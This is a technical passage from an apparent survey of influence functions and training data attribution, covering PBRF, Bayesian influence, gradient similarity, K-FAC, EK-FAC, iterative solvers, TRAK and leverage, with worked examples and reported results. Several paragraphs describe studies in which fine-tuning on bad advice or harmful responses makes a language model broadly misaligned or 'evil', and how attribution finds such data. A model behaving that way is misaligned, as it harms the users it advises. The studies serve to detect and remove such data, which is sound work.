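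$$D_i(y, y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s).$$

For the squared error $\tfrac12(y - t)^2$, where $t$ is the target, this is simply $\tfrac12(y - y^s)^2$. For cross-entropy, it amounts to training the model on its own current probabilities instead of the true labels. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\big(y_i(\theta), y_i(\theta_s)\big) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta_s\|^2,$$

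with $\varepsilon = -1/n$ for removal. The first term preserves the model's outputs on the training data, the second removes the pull of $z$, and the third preserves the parameters. At $\theta_s$ the gradient of the divergence is zero, so the term containing the network's own curvature drops out and the Hessian of the first term is exactly $G$. The initial response to a small weight is therefore $-(G + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta_s)$, the damped influence formula with the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

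For the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the effect of removing the 10 depends greatly on which question is asked. When training stopped at 2 after one gradient step, the real effect of removing the 10 was $-1$, while the influence function predicted $-2$. Continuing training from 2 to convergence without the 10 doesn't change the estimate, because 2 is already the mean of the remaining numbers. Without damping, the PBRF changes the estimate by $-2.67$.

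Bae and colleagues used a chain of comparisons to measure the five parts of the gap between influence estimates and retraining:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between a cold start and a warm start.
- The proximity gap is the effect of adding the penalty for moving the parameters.
- The non-convergence gap is the effect of replacing the training loss with the Bregman divergence.
- The linearisation error is the difference between the PBRF and its linear approximation.
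- The solver error is the difference between the exact solution of the linear problem and the estimate from LiSSA.

For each model they removed 20 random training examples, one at a time. Retraining from the original initialisation ran for one and a half times the original number of epochs (passes through the data). The other versions started from the trained model and ran for half the original number. The table gives the average distance between the two models' training-set outputs in each comparison.

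| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two medical data sets | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, concrete strength | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Small network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, handwritten digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
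| AlexNet, handwritten digits | 13.403 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 8.410 | 6.279 | 6.031 | 0.000 | 0.073 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5.827 | 4.435 | 3.280 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

In nearly every neural network, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were far larger than the two errors. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions answer a different question accurately. The distances alone are weak evidence for the accuracy, because removing one example probably moves the PBRF so little that a prediction of no change would also come close. The correlations between predicted and actual changes in test loss are more informative. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the Pearson correlations were:

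| Network | Retraining from initialisation | Retraining from trained model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 removals per model, the individual correlations with retraining are imprecise, but they are consistently lower than those with the PBRF. Rank correlations with the PBRF were lower for some networks, falling to 0.52 for LeNet. In a separate comparison on four data sets, results were similar with the true Hessian and with the Gauss-Newton Hessian $G$. Correlations were at least 0.85 with the PBRF and between $-0.19$ and 0.16 with retraining from initialisation, so using $G$ did not cause the mismatch with retraining.

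The high agreement is partly by design, because Bae and colleagues constructed the PBRF so that the influence formula would be its linear approximation. A less tailored test continued training twice from the same model, once with the example and once without, and subtracted the results to cancel most of the effect of longer training. The differences correlated with influence estimates at between 0.52 and 0.92 on the four data sets, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for ordinary retraining from the trained model. The formula therefore captures some of the real effect of removing an example that ordinary retraining obscures.

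A leave-one-out effect describes the model that training would have produced without the example. The PBRF describes how the current model would change if it stopped fitting that example while its parameters and other predictions stayed close to what they are now. The PBRF can be enough for finding faulty data. On handwritten digits with 10% of the labels replaced at random, checking 20% of the training set, chosen by PBRF score, found more than 80% of the wrong labels. The PBRF is less suitable for deciding whether a model would have acquired an ability without certain data, because its penalties preserve most of what the model has already learned.

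In Bae and colleagues' experiments, stronger damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap. An influence estimate can therefore match its PBRF more closely while moving further from the effect of retraining. Stronger regularisation during training reduced all five parts of the error, but it also changes the model being explained.

### Sampling nearby models instead of inverting

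Bayesian influence functions avoid the inverse by considering a whole distribution of parameters around the trained model. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use the distribution

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2\right),$$

which favours parameters with a low training loss that lie close to $\hat\theta$. The influence of $z_i$ is now the derivative of the average output under this distribution with respect to the example's weight. Increasing the weight by a small amount $\delta$ multiplies the density by about $1 - \delta L(z_i, \theta)$. After rescaling, so that the probabilities again add up to 1, the derivative is

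$$-\operatorname{Cov}\big(L(z_i, \theta),\, f(\theta)\big).$$

If a test loss tends to rise and fall with the loss on a training example, their covariance is positive and the example is helpful. The calculation does not divide by curvature, and negative curvature causes no problems. The penalty keeps the distribution well defined as long as the losses are never negative.

When the loss is approximately quadratic around $\hat\theta$, the distribution is a Gaussian with covariance matrix $(H + \gamma I)^{-1}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the summed loss. The leading term of the Bayesian influence is then the ordinary damped influence function. Further terms involve the second and higher derivatives of the output and the loss, which the ordinary formula ignores.

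Influence along flat directions still depends on the arbitrary choice of $\gamma$. For the line of minima, the Bayesian influence on $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ is exactly $-1/\gamma$, the same as with damping. The method can improve on a damped Hessian where the loss is far from quadratic, but it cannot provide information about directions that the training data leave undetermined.

Kreer and colleagues sample the distribution by taking gradient steps with random noise. They compute the losses on all the training and test examples of interest at each sampled point, then calculate the covariances. To test the scores, they trained a ResNet-9 with about two million parameters on CIFAR-10 and compared the scores' predictions with the results of 100 models retrained on random subsets. Their method matched the linear datamodeling score (LDS) of EK-FAC, a structured approximation of the Gauss-Newton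 Hessian that takes little compute. It did slightly better with few examples and slightly worse, within the margin of error, with many. Both methods beat gradient similarity and a single-model version of TRAK.

The LDS varied substantially across random seeds, although the values for the different methods rose and fell together. The retrained models were trained for only one epoch, compared with eight for the model that supplied the attribution scores, which makes the test less direct.

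The method did worse on a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, on Wikipedia text and obtained an LDS of 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity. The standard deviations were all above 0.1, but 0.110 was already the best result from a wide search over sampling settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the low score to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

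Which method is faster depends on the size of the model and the number of scores. EK-FAC was about five times faster for the ResNet-9. On the largest Pythia models timed, Bayesian influence was about a hundred times faster, because EK-FAC must first build its approximation, which took up 41 GiB of disk space for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. That test used only 400 training sequences and 18 queries. With many more queries, EK-FAC can spread its setup time over more scores, while the Bayesian method has to evaluate every additional example at every sampled point. Kreer and colleagues did not retrain these larger models, so they have no matching measurement of accuracy for them.

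The sampling introduces further approximations. A finite number of samples makes the covariance noisy, and the sampler may not reach the intended distribution. One must also choose $\gamma$, which ranged from 300 to 50,000 across the experiments, and a factor that scales the training loss. On CIFAR-10 the scores were stable over a wide range of settings as long as the sampling converged, but on the language model they were sensitive to the settings. For language models, Kreer and colleagues also varied only some of the weights, usually those in the attention layers.

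Bayesian influence scores can even differ in sign from those of a Hessian-based method. For a photograph of a lemon, Bayesian influence rated pictures of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC rated them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right, because oranges could help a model recognise fruit in general but make it worse at telling one fruit from another. Their sampling settings may determine which effect the score reflects, but they have not yet tested this. The sampling distribution also changes with the model at its centre, so *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) warns against comparing absolute scores from different stages of training.

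## Treating the Hessian as the identity

The cheapest way to deal with a Hessian that is hard to invert is to leave it out. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix $I$ turns the influence formula into

$$I_f(z) \approx -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

The dot product on the right, without its minus sign, is gradient similarity. If the output is a test loss, a positive dot product means that a small gradient descent step on the training example also lowers the test loss, so the example counts as helpful. Many implementations divide the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine and stops a few examples with very large gradients from dominating the ranking. Extremely strong damping gives the same ranking as the dot product, because $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ approaches $I/\lambda$ as $\lambda$ grows, and the factor $1/\lambda$ is the same for every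 example.

Researchers use gradient similarity in large models because it requires less computation. Even an approximate Hessian usually takes at least one extra pass over the training data. Gradient similarity needs only one gradient per training example and a dot product for each query, and Sindlinger and colleagues report that it needs by far the least computation of the three methods they compared. For a model with a billion parameters, a single gradient takes about 4 GB in 32-bit precision, so researchers usually compress the gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix, which approximately preserves dot products. They can then store the compressed gradients and reuse them for every new query. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source attribution library for large language models that offers the identity alongside several estimates of the Hessian.

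### How the sign reverses

Suppose a model has two parameters and the Hessian is $H = \operatorname{diag}(100, 1)$, so the training loss curves 100 times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second. The test loss has gradient $(1, 1)$, and the loss on the training example has gradient $(3, -1)$.

| Score | First parameter | Second parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 3 | −1 | 2 |
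| Product with $H^{-1}$ | 0.03 | −1 | −0.97 |

According to gradient similarity, the example is helpful and removing it would raise the test loss. The influence function predicts that removing it would lower the test loss. They disagree because gradient similarity ignores curvature. The example's gradient is three times as large for the first parameter as for the second, but the loss on the rest of the training data curves 100 times as sharply along the first parameter.

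The amount by which the inverse Hessian can turn a gradient depends on the condition number $\kappa$, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. Let $M$ and $m$ be these two eigenvalues, both positive, and let $u = H^{-1}g$ be the corrected version of a gradient $g$. Every eigenvalue $\lambda$ satisfies $(\lambda - m)(M - \lambda) \ge 0$, which rearranges to

$$\lambda^2 + mM \le (m + M)\lambda.$$

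Along each eigenvector, the component of $g$ is $\lambda$ times the component of $u$. Multiplying the inequality by the squared component of $u$ and adding up over all eigenvectors therefore gives

$$\|g\|^2 + mM\|u\|^2 \le (m + M)\, g^\top u.$$

The left side is at least $2\sqrt{mM}\,\|g\|\|u\|$, because $(\|g\| - \sqrt{mM}\,\|u\|)^2$ cannot be negative. Dividing by the lengths gives a lower bound on the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

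$$\cos(g, H^{-1}g) = \frac{g^\top u}{\|g\|\|u\|} \ge \frac{2\sqrt{mM}}{m + M} = \frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{1 + \kappa}.$$

For $\kappa = 100$ the bound is 0.198. The gradient $(10, 1)$ reaches it, since the angle between it and its corrected version, $(0.1, 1)$, is 79 degrees.

The angle is always below 90 degrees, so the identity gives the right sign for an example's influence on its own loss. But attribution usually compares two different gradients. If they are already far apart, the extra rotation can push the angle between them past 90 degrees and reverse the sign of their inner product. A positive score is certain to have the right sign only if the cosine between the two original gradients exceeds $(\kappa - 1)/(\kappa + 1)$, and a negative score only if the cosine is below $-(\kappa - 1)/(\kappa + 1)$.

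| Condition number κ | Largest possible angle | Cosine needed for a certain sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0 |
| 3.2 | 32° | 0.52 |
| 100 | 79° | 0.98 |
| 15,000 | 89° | 0.9999 |

In the two-parameter example, the cosine between the gradients is 0.45, far below the required 0.98. Neural networks have much larger condition numbers, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for them. But the bound describes the worst case, and a typical gradient may turn less.

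*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) gives a sense of the typical error, although it concerns estimates of a model's uncertainty. It compared estimates based on the identity and on the Hessian with a slower sampling method. For a linear model with two parameters and a condition number of 3.2, the correlations with sampling were 0.98 for the identity and 1.00 for the Hessian. For a nonlinear model with 97 parameters and a condition number of about 15,000, they were 0.73 and 0.93. These estimates pair each gradient with itself, so they can't have the wrong sign. The identity could cause worse errors in attribution, where the sign can change.

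### One gradient step and many

Gradient similarity is exactly the right score for a different question. If a model takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ on an example $z$, its parameters move by $-\eta \nabla L(z, \theta)$, and to first order its output changes by

$$-\eta\, \nabla f(\theta)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta).$$

One gradient step on a training example changes the model's output by an amount roughly proportional to the dot product of the example's loss gradient and the output's gradient. This estimate doesn't use the Hessian of the training loss because it leaves out how the other examples would counteract the change if training continued. It is exact if the output is linear in the parameters and very accurate if the step is small. Both gradients must come from the model before the step. TracIn therefore sums these products over checkpoints saved during training, while gradient similarity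 at the final model describes the effect of one more step.

In the example with two parameters, gradient similarity and the influence function are both correct, but they measure different things. To see how one result turns into the other, suppose the model starts at the minimum of its loss, we give the training example a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, and gradient descent continues on all the data with step size 0.001.

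| Further steps | Change in test loss, divided by ε |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.002 |
| 10 | −0.010 |
| 100 | +0.065 |
| 1,000 | +0.60 |
| To convergence | +0.97 |

The first parameter responds quickly but soon stops moving. The second responds slowly but moves much further, and after about 30 steps it affects the test loss more than the first does. This helps explain why Li and colleagues found almost no agreement between rankings based on one gradient step and rankings based on the inverse Hessian.

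The identity also does little harm when the eigenvalues are all similar, or when the gradients lie mostly in directions of similar curvature, because dividing by the curvature then rescales all scores by about the same factor. A rough ranking may also be enough for some purposes, as in a study of emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of harmful response makes it behave badly in general.

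In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the open-weight model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. A second language model judged about 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers to general questions to be misaligned. The researchers then ranked the training examples by influence, removed a fifth of them and fine-tuned again, averaging over 12 runs. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth barely changed it.

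Across three kinds of bad advice, the EK-FAC approximation to the Hessian separated the examples only slightly better than the cosine between gradients. Paulo and colleagues therefore used the much faster cosine for ten other models. In all ten, removing the most influential fifth of the training data left the model less misaligned than removing the least influential fifth. Gradient similarity may have worked well here because the fine-tuning lasted only about 370 steps and trained only a small set of added weights. Comparing fifths also hides ranking errors within each fifth.

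Gradient similarity also did almost as well as EK-FAC in Kreer and colleagues' test on Pythia-14M. But it was consistently the weakest of the three methods in models that Sindlinger and colleagues trained from scratch.

Gradient similarity may also favour features that many training examples share, because it omits the inverse Hessian's reweighting. For cross-entropy, the Gauss-Newton curvature in a direction is the average squared gradient in that direction, with labels drawn from the model's predictions. A feature that affects the gradients of many examples therefore tends to have high curvature, and the inverse Hessian reduces its weight.

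The format of an answer could be such a feature. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true/false, multiple choice and JSON. They then measured the average cosine between the gradients of different sets of questions, corrected for noise. The cosine was about 0.4 for sets from different benchmarks with similar formats, and about zero for the same benchmark in two different kinds of format. The pattern held in eight models from four families.

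Kim and colleagues found the same bias in examples selected by LESS, which relies on gradient similarity. When the target was MMLU, a multiple-choice test, LESS selected examples with single-letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the data. These examples may still have been useful, because practice with the right format can raise a benchmark score. But high gradient similarity doesn't show that two examples need the same knowledge or skill. Kim and colleagues compared gradients without a curvature correction, so it's unclear how much an inverse Hessian would reduce the bias.

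### From concept influence to a simple filter

*Concept Influence* simplifies this further to a score that needs no gradients. It starts with an output that measures a concept, such as an "evil" persona. The output is $v^\top a(x_{\text{test}})$, where $a(x)$ is the list of numbers (activations) that one layer computes for an input $x$, and $v$ is a direction in activation space that represents the concept.

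Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of these activations with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output is $J(x_{\text{test}})^\top v$. For the parameters that affect this layer, the gradient of the training loss is $J(z)^\top \nabla_a L(z)$, where $\nabla_a L$ is the gradient with respect to the activations. Setting $H = I$ gives

$$I_v(z) \approx -v^\top M\, \nabla_a L(z), \qquad M = J(x_{\text{test}})\, J(z)^\top.$$

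The matrix $M$ relates changes in the activations on the training example to changes on the test prompt. The next step sets $M = I$ as well:

$$I_v(z) \approx -v^\top \nabla_a L(z).$$

The score no longer depends on the test prompt. For a single linear layer $a = Wh$, where $h$ is the layer's input and $W$ its weights, $M = (h_{\text{test}}^\top h_z)\, I$. The factor $h_{\text{test}}^\top h_z$ varies between training examples because it measures how similar each training input is to the test input. Setting it to 1 treats every training example as equally relevant to the prompt.

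Two more changes remove the remaining gradient. Projection difference replaces $-\nabla_a L$ with the difference between the activations on the training response $y$ and on the response $y'$ that the model would give by itself:

$$v^\top \left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right].$$

This step is a heuristic. It would be exact if the loss were half the squared distance between the two sets of activations, which is not how language models are normally trained. *Concept Influence* also leaves out the minus sign in the derivation. The step needs it because training moves the activations against the gradient, and so towards the training response. The vector filter then drops the model's own response and keeps only $v^\top a(x, y)$. This measures how strongly a training response expresses the concept, even when the model would already have given a similar response and has little to learn from it.

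*Concept Influence* reports these times for scoring 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The vector filter is about 20 times as fast as concept influence, and the real gap is larger because the times in the table exclude estimating the inverse Hessian. Because of this exclusion, most of the measured speedup probably comes from $M = I$, which makes parameter gradients unnecessary, rather than from $H = I$. Projection difference is slower than the vector filter because the model has to generate its own response to every training prompt.

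To test accuracy, *Concept Influence* fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on four data sets, each half harmless and half harmful, then fine-tuned it again without the highest-scoring examples. Concept influence with an EK-FAC Hessian reduced the "evil" score the most in all four. For bad medical advice and extreme opinions, the two fast methods also beat ordinary influence functions.

The fast methods did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, half of which had wrong solutions. The vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples, and projection difference was less reliable than the methods that use gradients. This is probably because a wrong calculation doesn't look evil, so its activations do not point along $v$. Training on it can still change the parameters so that the model behaves worse elsewhere, but a score based only on activations cannot detect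 this.

The vector filter gave its best result on OASST1, a set of human-written assistant conversations, about 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8, the best result of any method tested. The filter works well here because toxic text openly expresses the concept it looks for. The result is weak evidence for $H = I$ as an approximation, because the filter's final score no longer estimates how training changes the parameters.

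### Better approximations to the Hessian

Between the identity and the full Hessian there are several compromises. The simplest keeps only the diagonal of $H$ and divides each parameter's gradient by its own curvature. This would fix the example with $H = \operatorname{diag}(100, 1)$ completely, but it ignores interactions between parameters. Consider

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

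The diagonal of this matrix is the identity, although its eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01. For the gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$, the diagonal approximation gives a product of 1, while the full inverse gives about $-49$.

A block-diagonal approximation keeps the interactions between parameters in the same layer and ignores those between layers, which lets one invert each layer's block separately. The blocks are still too large for big models. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block has about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries.

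K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes these blocks manageable. In a linear layer, the gradient for one example is the matrix $s a^\top$, where $a$ is now the layer's input and $s$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. K-FAC assumes that inputs and output gradients are statistically independent. It then needs only the average of $aa^\top$, called $A$, and the average of $ss^\top$, called $S$. Multiplying a gradient matrix $X$ by the inverse of the block reduces to

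$$S^{-1} X A^{-1}.$$

For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, $A$ and $S$ together have about 34 million entries.

K-FAC's independence assumption can produce the wrong curvature even for a single weight. Suppose $a$ and $s$ are both 2 for half the examples and both 0 for the rest. The true curvature, the average of $a^2 s^2$, is 8. If instead $s$ is 2 when $a$ is 0, and 0 when $a$ is 2, the true curvature is 0. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $s^2$ and gets 4 in both cases.

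EK-FAC corrects this kind of error. It keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but directly measures the average squared gradient along each one, which requires another pass over the data. In the example with one weight, it recovers the true curvature. In a real layer, the eigenvectors can also be wrong, and EK-FAC does not correct them.

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested whether these refinements improve attribution. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and retrained about 5,000 times for each setting to measure the linear datamodeling score (LDS). More accurate curvature estimates generally gave a higher LDS. The full Hessian scored highest or tied with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, followed by the block-diagonal Gauss-Newton Hessian, EK-FAC and then K-FAC.

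For an eight-layer network, the table shows how much each of the four steps from the full Hessian to K-FAC contributes to the total curvature error and to the total drop in LDS.

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | LDS loss, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | LDS loss, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Gauss-Newton to block-diagonal | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
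| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

The approximation steps with the largest numerical error did not always harm attribution the most. Early in training, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian added only 4% of the error but accounted for 72% of the fall in LDS. In the fully trained network, ignoring interactions between layers did the most harm. These shares come from tiny networks without damping, so they may not carry over to larger ones. Sindlinger and colleagues, for example, saw no clear benefit from EK-FAC over K-FAC in their language models and used K-FAC.

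TrackStar, a method designed for language models, builds its curvature matrix from compressed gradients, using the actual training labels instead of labels drawn from the model's predictions. The resulting matrix only loosely approximates the Hessian. Quirke and colleagues compared TrackStar with EK-FAC on the small language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. With 400 retrained models, the LDS was 0.257 for EK-FAC and 0.184 for TrackStar. Some of the difference may come from compression, since EK-FAC used full gradients in this test. An exact derivative through the whole training run reached 0.983, so assumptions other than the form of the Hessian may account for much of the remaining error.

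### Solving for the inverse step by step

K-FAC and EK-FAC have a fixed error that more computing time cannot reduce. Iterative solvers such as LiSSA avoid this by approaching the exact product of the damped inverse and the output's gradient. Starting from a guess $u_0$, they repeat

$$u_{k+1} = u_k - \alpha (G + \lambda I) u_k + \alpha \nabla f,$$

where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian and $\alpha$ is a step size. The update stops changing $u$ when $(G + \lambda I)u = \nabla f$, which is the desired solution. Each update needs only the product of $G$ with a vector, which a program can compute without writing $G$ down.

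The solver is slow along flat directions because its step size must be small enough for the sharpest one. With curvatures of 100 and 1, no damping and $\alpha = 0.01$, the solver finds the first component in one step but needs 459 steps to get within 1% of the second, starting from zero. Stopping after $J$ steps acts like extra damping of about $1/(\alpha J)$. Many implementations start from $u_0 = \nabla f$, so the score before any steps is gradient similarity, and the final score may still be close to it if the solver stops early.

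*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* speeds up the solver with an algorithm called ASTRA. ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC answer, and further steps remove the remaining error. It multiplies each correction by the damped EK-FAC inverse, which makes steps longer in flat directions and shorter in sharp ones. ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while LiSSA can need thousands.

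The more accurate inverse improved attribution in almost every experiment, and the models tested included image classifiers, regression models and GPT-2. With a single trained model, ASTRA had an LDS of about 0.5 in many experiments, and averaging scores over several trained models often raised it to about 0.6. The gain over EK-FAC was especially large for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where averaged ASTRA scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes additional assumptions for convolutional layers, which may explain its low score.

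A further experiment on handwritten digits and clothing images tested where the improvement came from by splitting the solution into high-curvature and low-curvature directions, according to the EK-FAC eigenvalues, and computing the LDS with and without the low-curvature ones. Leaving them out lowered the LDS substantially. As the solver ran, the LDS kept rising after the high-curvature directions had converged, because the low-curvature ones were still improving.

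This result is evidence against using the identity, which gives flat directions much less relative weight than the inverse Hessian does. It is also evidence against keeping only the leading eigenvectors, at least in these networks. LiSSA has done worse than simple dot products in some published comparisons, possibly also because its solver had not converged.

### Random projection and the theory of TRAK

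TRAK keeps a matrix inverse but makes it affordable by shrinking the gradients first. It replaces the network with a model that is linear in the parameters near their trained values, then uses a random projection to compress each gradient from $d$ numbers to $k$. Finally, it applies a leave-one-out formula for the linear model. In practice TRAK also treats the second derivative of each example's loss as 1, so it uses the identity for one part of the curvature. Apart from a factor for the model's error on the training example, the score is

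$$\phi_{\text{test}}^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the compressed gradient of the model's output on training example $i$ and $\Phi$ is the matrix whose rows are these gradients.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) works out how much error each approximation adds when there are many examples and parameters. It compares two extreme cases, in which the test point is either the training example itself or unrelated to the training data. The linear model caused a large error, of the same order as the true influence, but preserved the gap between the two cases. The leave-one-out formula added a much smaller error, which shrinks relative to the influence as the training set grows.

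Random projection can close the gap between an example's score for itself and its scores for unrelated test points. It multiplies the self-score by a factor of order $k/d$, but the typical score for an unrelated test point by the larger factor $\sqrt{k/d}$. By the formula above, the self-scores sum to exactly $k$ over the training set, compared with $d$ before projection, so their average is multiplied by $k/d$. For an unrelated test point, the squared scores sum to roughly $k/n$ instead of $d/n$, so the typical score is multiplied by roughly $\sqrt{k/d}$.

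In a simulation with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of examples' influence on themselves by the 95th percentile of their influence on unrelated test points. A ratio above 1 means that the two sets of influence values are mostly separate.

| Score | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| Linear model | 1.49 |
| With the leave-one-out formula | 1.49 |
| Compressed to 150 dimensions | 1.42 |
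| Compressed to 100 dimensions | 1.11 |
| Compressed to 50 dimensions | 0.89 |
| Compressed to 20 dimensions | 0.42 |

TRAK can therefore identify the training examples that matter most for an output if $k$ is large enough, but it does not preserve the exact ranking. $k$ must be much larger than $d$ divided by the squared length of the true parameter vector. Gradient similarity is less sensitive to compression, because a random projection preserves dot products on average and gradient similarity does not then apply an inverse that would shrink them unevenly.

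The main theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples and a well-conditioned Hessian, so they don't cover most large networks. Tong and colleagues saw similar behaviour in experiments on CIFAR-10, where the data may not satisfy these assumptions. The linear model distorted the size of the influence but preserved much of the ranking, and strong compression degraded the ranking further.

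## From an infinitesimal change to removing an example or a group

A better Hessian gives a more accurate derivative, but the derivative describes only the very start of a change in weight. Removal takes the weight all the way to zero. To see how much this matters, let $S$ be a group of $k$ training examples and let $q(t)$ be the model's output after training with the weight of each example in $S$ reduced by a fraction $t$. The true effect of removing the group is $q(1) - q(0)$, and the influence function predicts $q'(0)$. If $q$ is twice differentiable, Taylor's theorem gives

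$$q(1) - q(0) = q'(0) + \tfrac12 q''(s)$$

for some $s$ between 0 and 1. The last term, the Taylor remainder, is the error. When the removed examples all push the output the same way, the prediction is roughly proportional to $k/n$ and the remainder to $(k/n)^2$. Removing one image out of 55,000 therefore tends to cause little error, while removing a tenth of the data can cause a lot.

Removing the 10 from the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 lowers the mean from 4 to 2. The full Taylor series for this change is $-1.5 - 0.375 - 0.094 - \dots = -2$, but the influence function keeps only the first term.

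The remainder also includes any curvature in the output itself. When the output was the loss on a new data point, 5, the predicted rise was 1.5 and the true rise was 4. Using the true movement of the estimate would have increased the prediction only to 2.

### Leverage and the exact effect of one example

In linear regression we can work out the error in the parameters exactly. Let example $i$ have features $x_i$, target $y_i$ and loss $\tfrac12(x_i^\top\theta - y_i)^2$. Write $r_i = x_i^\top\hat\theta - y_i$ for the model's error on it, and let $A = \sum_j x_j x_j^\top$, which is the Hessian of the summed loss. The gradients of all the examples add up to zero at $\hat\theta$, so without example $i$ the remaining gradient is $-x_i r_i$. The remaining loss is quadratic with Hessian $A - x_i x_i^\top$, and its minimum therefore satisfies

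$$(A - x_i x_i^\top)(\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta) = x_i r_i.$$

Now define the leverage of the example as $h_i = x_i^\top A^{-1} x_i$. Multiplying out shows that $(A - x_i x_i^\top)A^{-1}x_i = (1 - h_i)\,x_i$, so the solution is

$$\theta_{-i} - \hat\theta = \frac{A^{-1} x_i r_i}{1 - h_i}.$$

The influence function predicts the numerator and omits the factor $1/(1-h_i)$, so it gives 90% of the true effect when the leverage is 0.1, 50% at 0.5 and 10% at 0.9. When estimating a mean, we set $x_i = 1$ for every data point, so with four points $A = 4$ and each leverage is $\tfrac14$. Dividing the influence estimate of $-1.5$ by $1 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac34$ gives the true change of $-2$.

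Leverage measures how much the model's prediction for an example rises when that example's own target rises by 1. It lies between 0 and 1, and the leverages of all $n$ training examples add up to the number of parameters, $d$. The average is $d/n$, which is tiny when there are far more examples than parameters. But a linear regression with 3,289 features and 4,137 examples, the size of a common spam data set, would have an average leverage of 0.80 without regularisation. The influence function would then typically capture only about a fifth of the true effect.

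The missing factor differs between examples, so it can change their order. Suppose removing one example has a predicted effect of $-1$ and a leverage of 0.5, while another has a predicted effect of $-1.5$ and a leverage of 0.1. The true effects are $-2$ and about $-1.67$, so their order reverses. Statisticians have known the exact formula since the 1970s, but Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that machine learning researchers widely regard influence functions as accurate for linear models. They prove that even in linear regression, the example with the highest influence score may not be the most influential.

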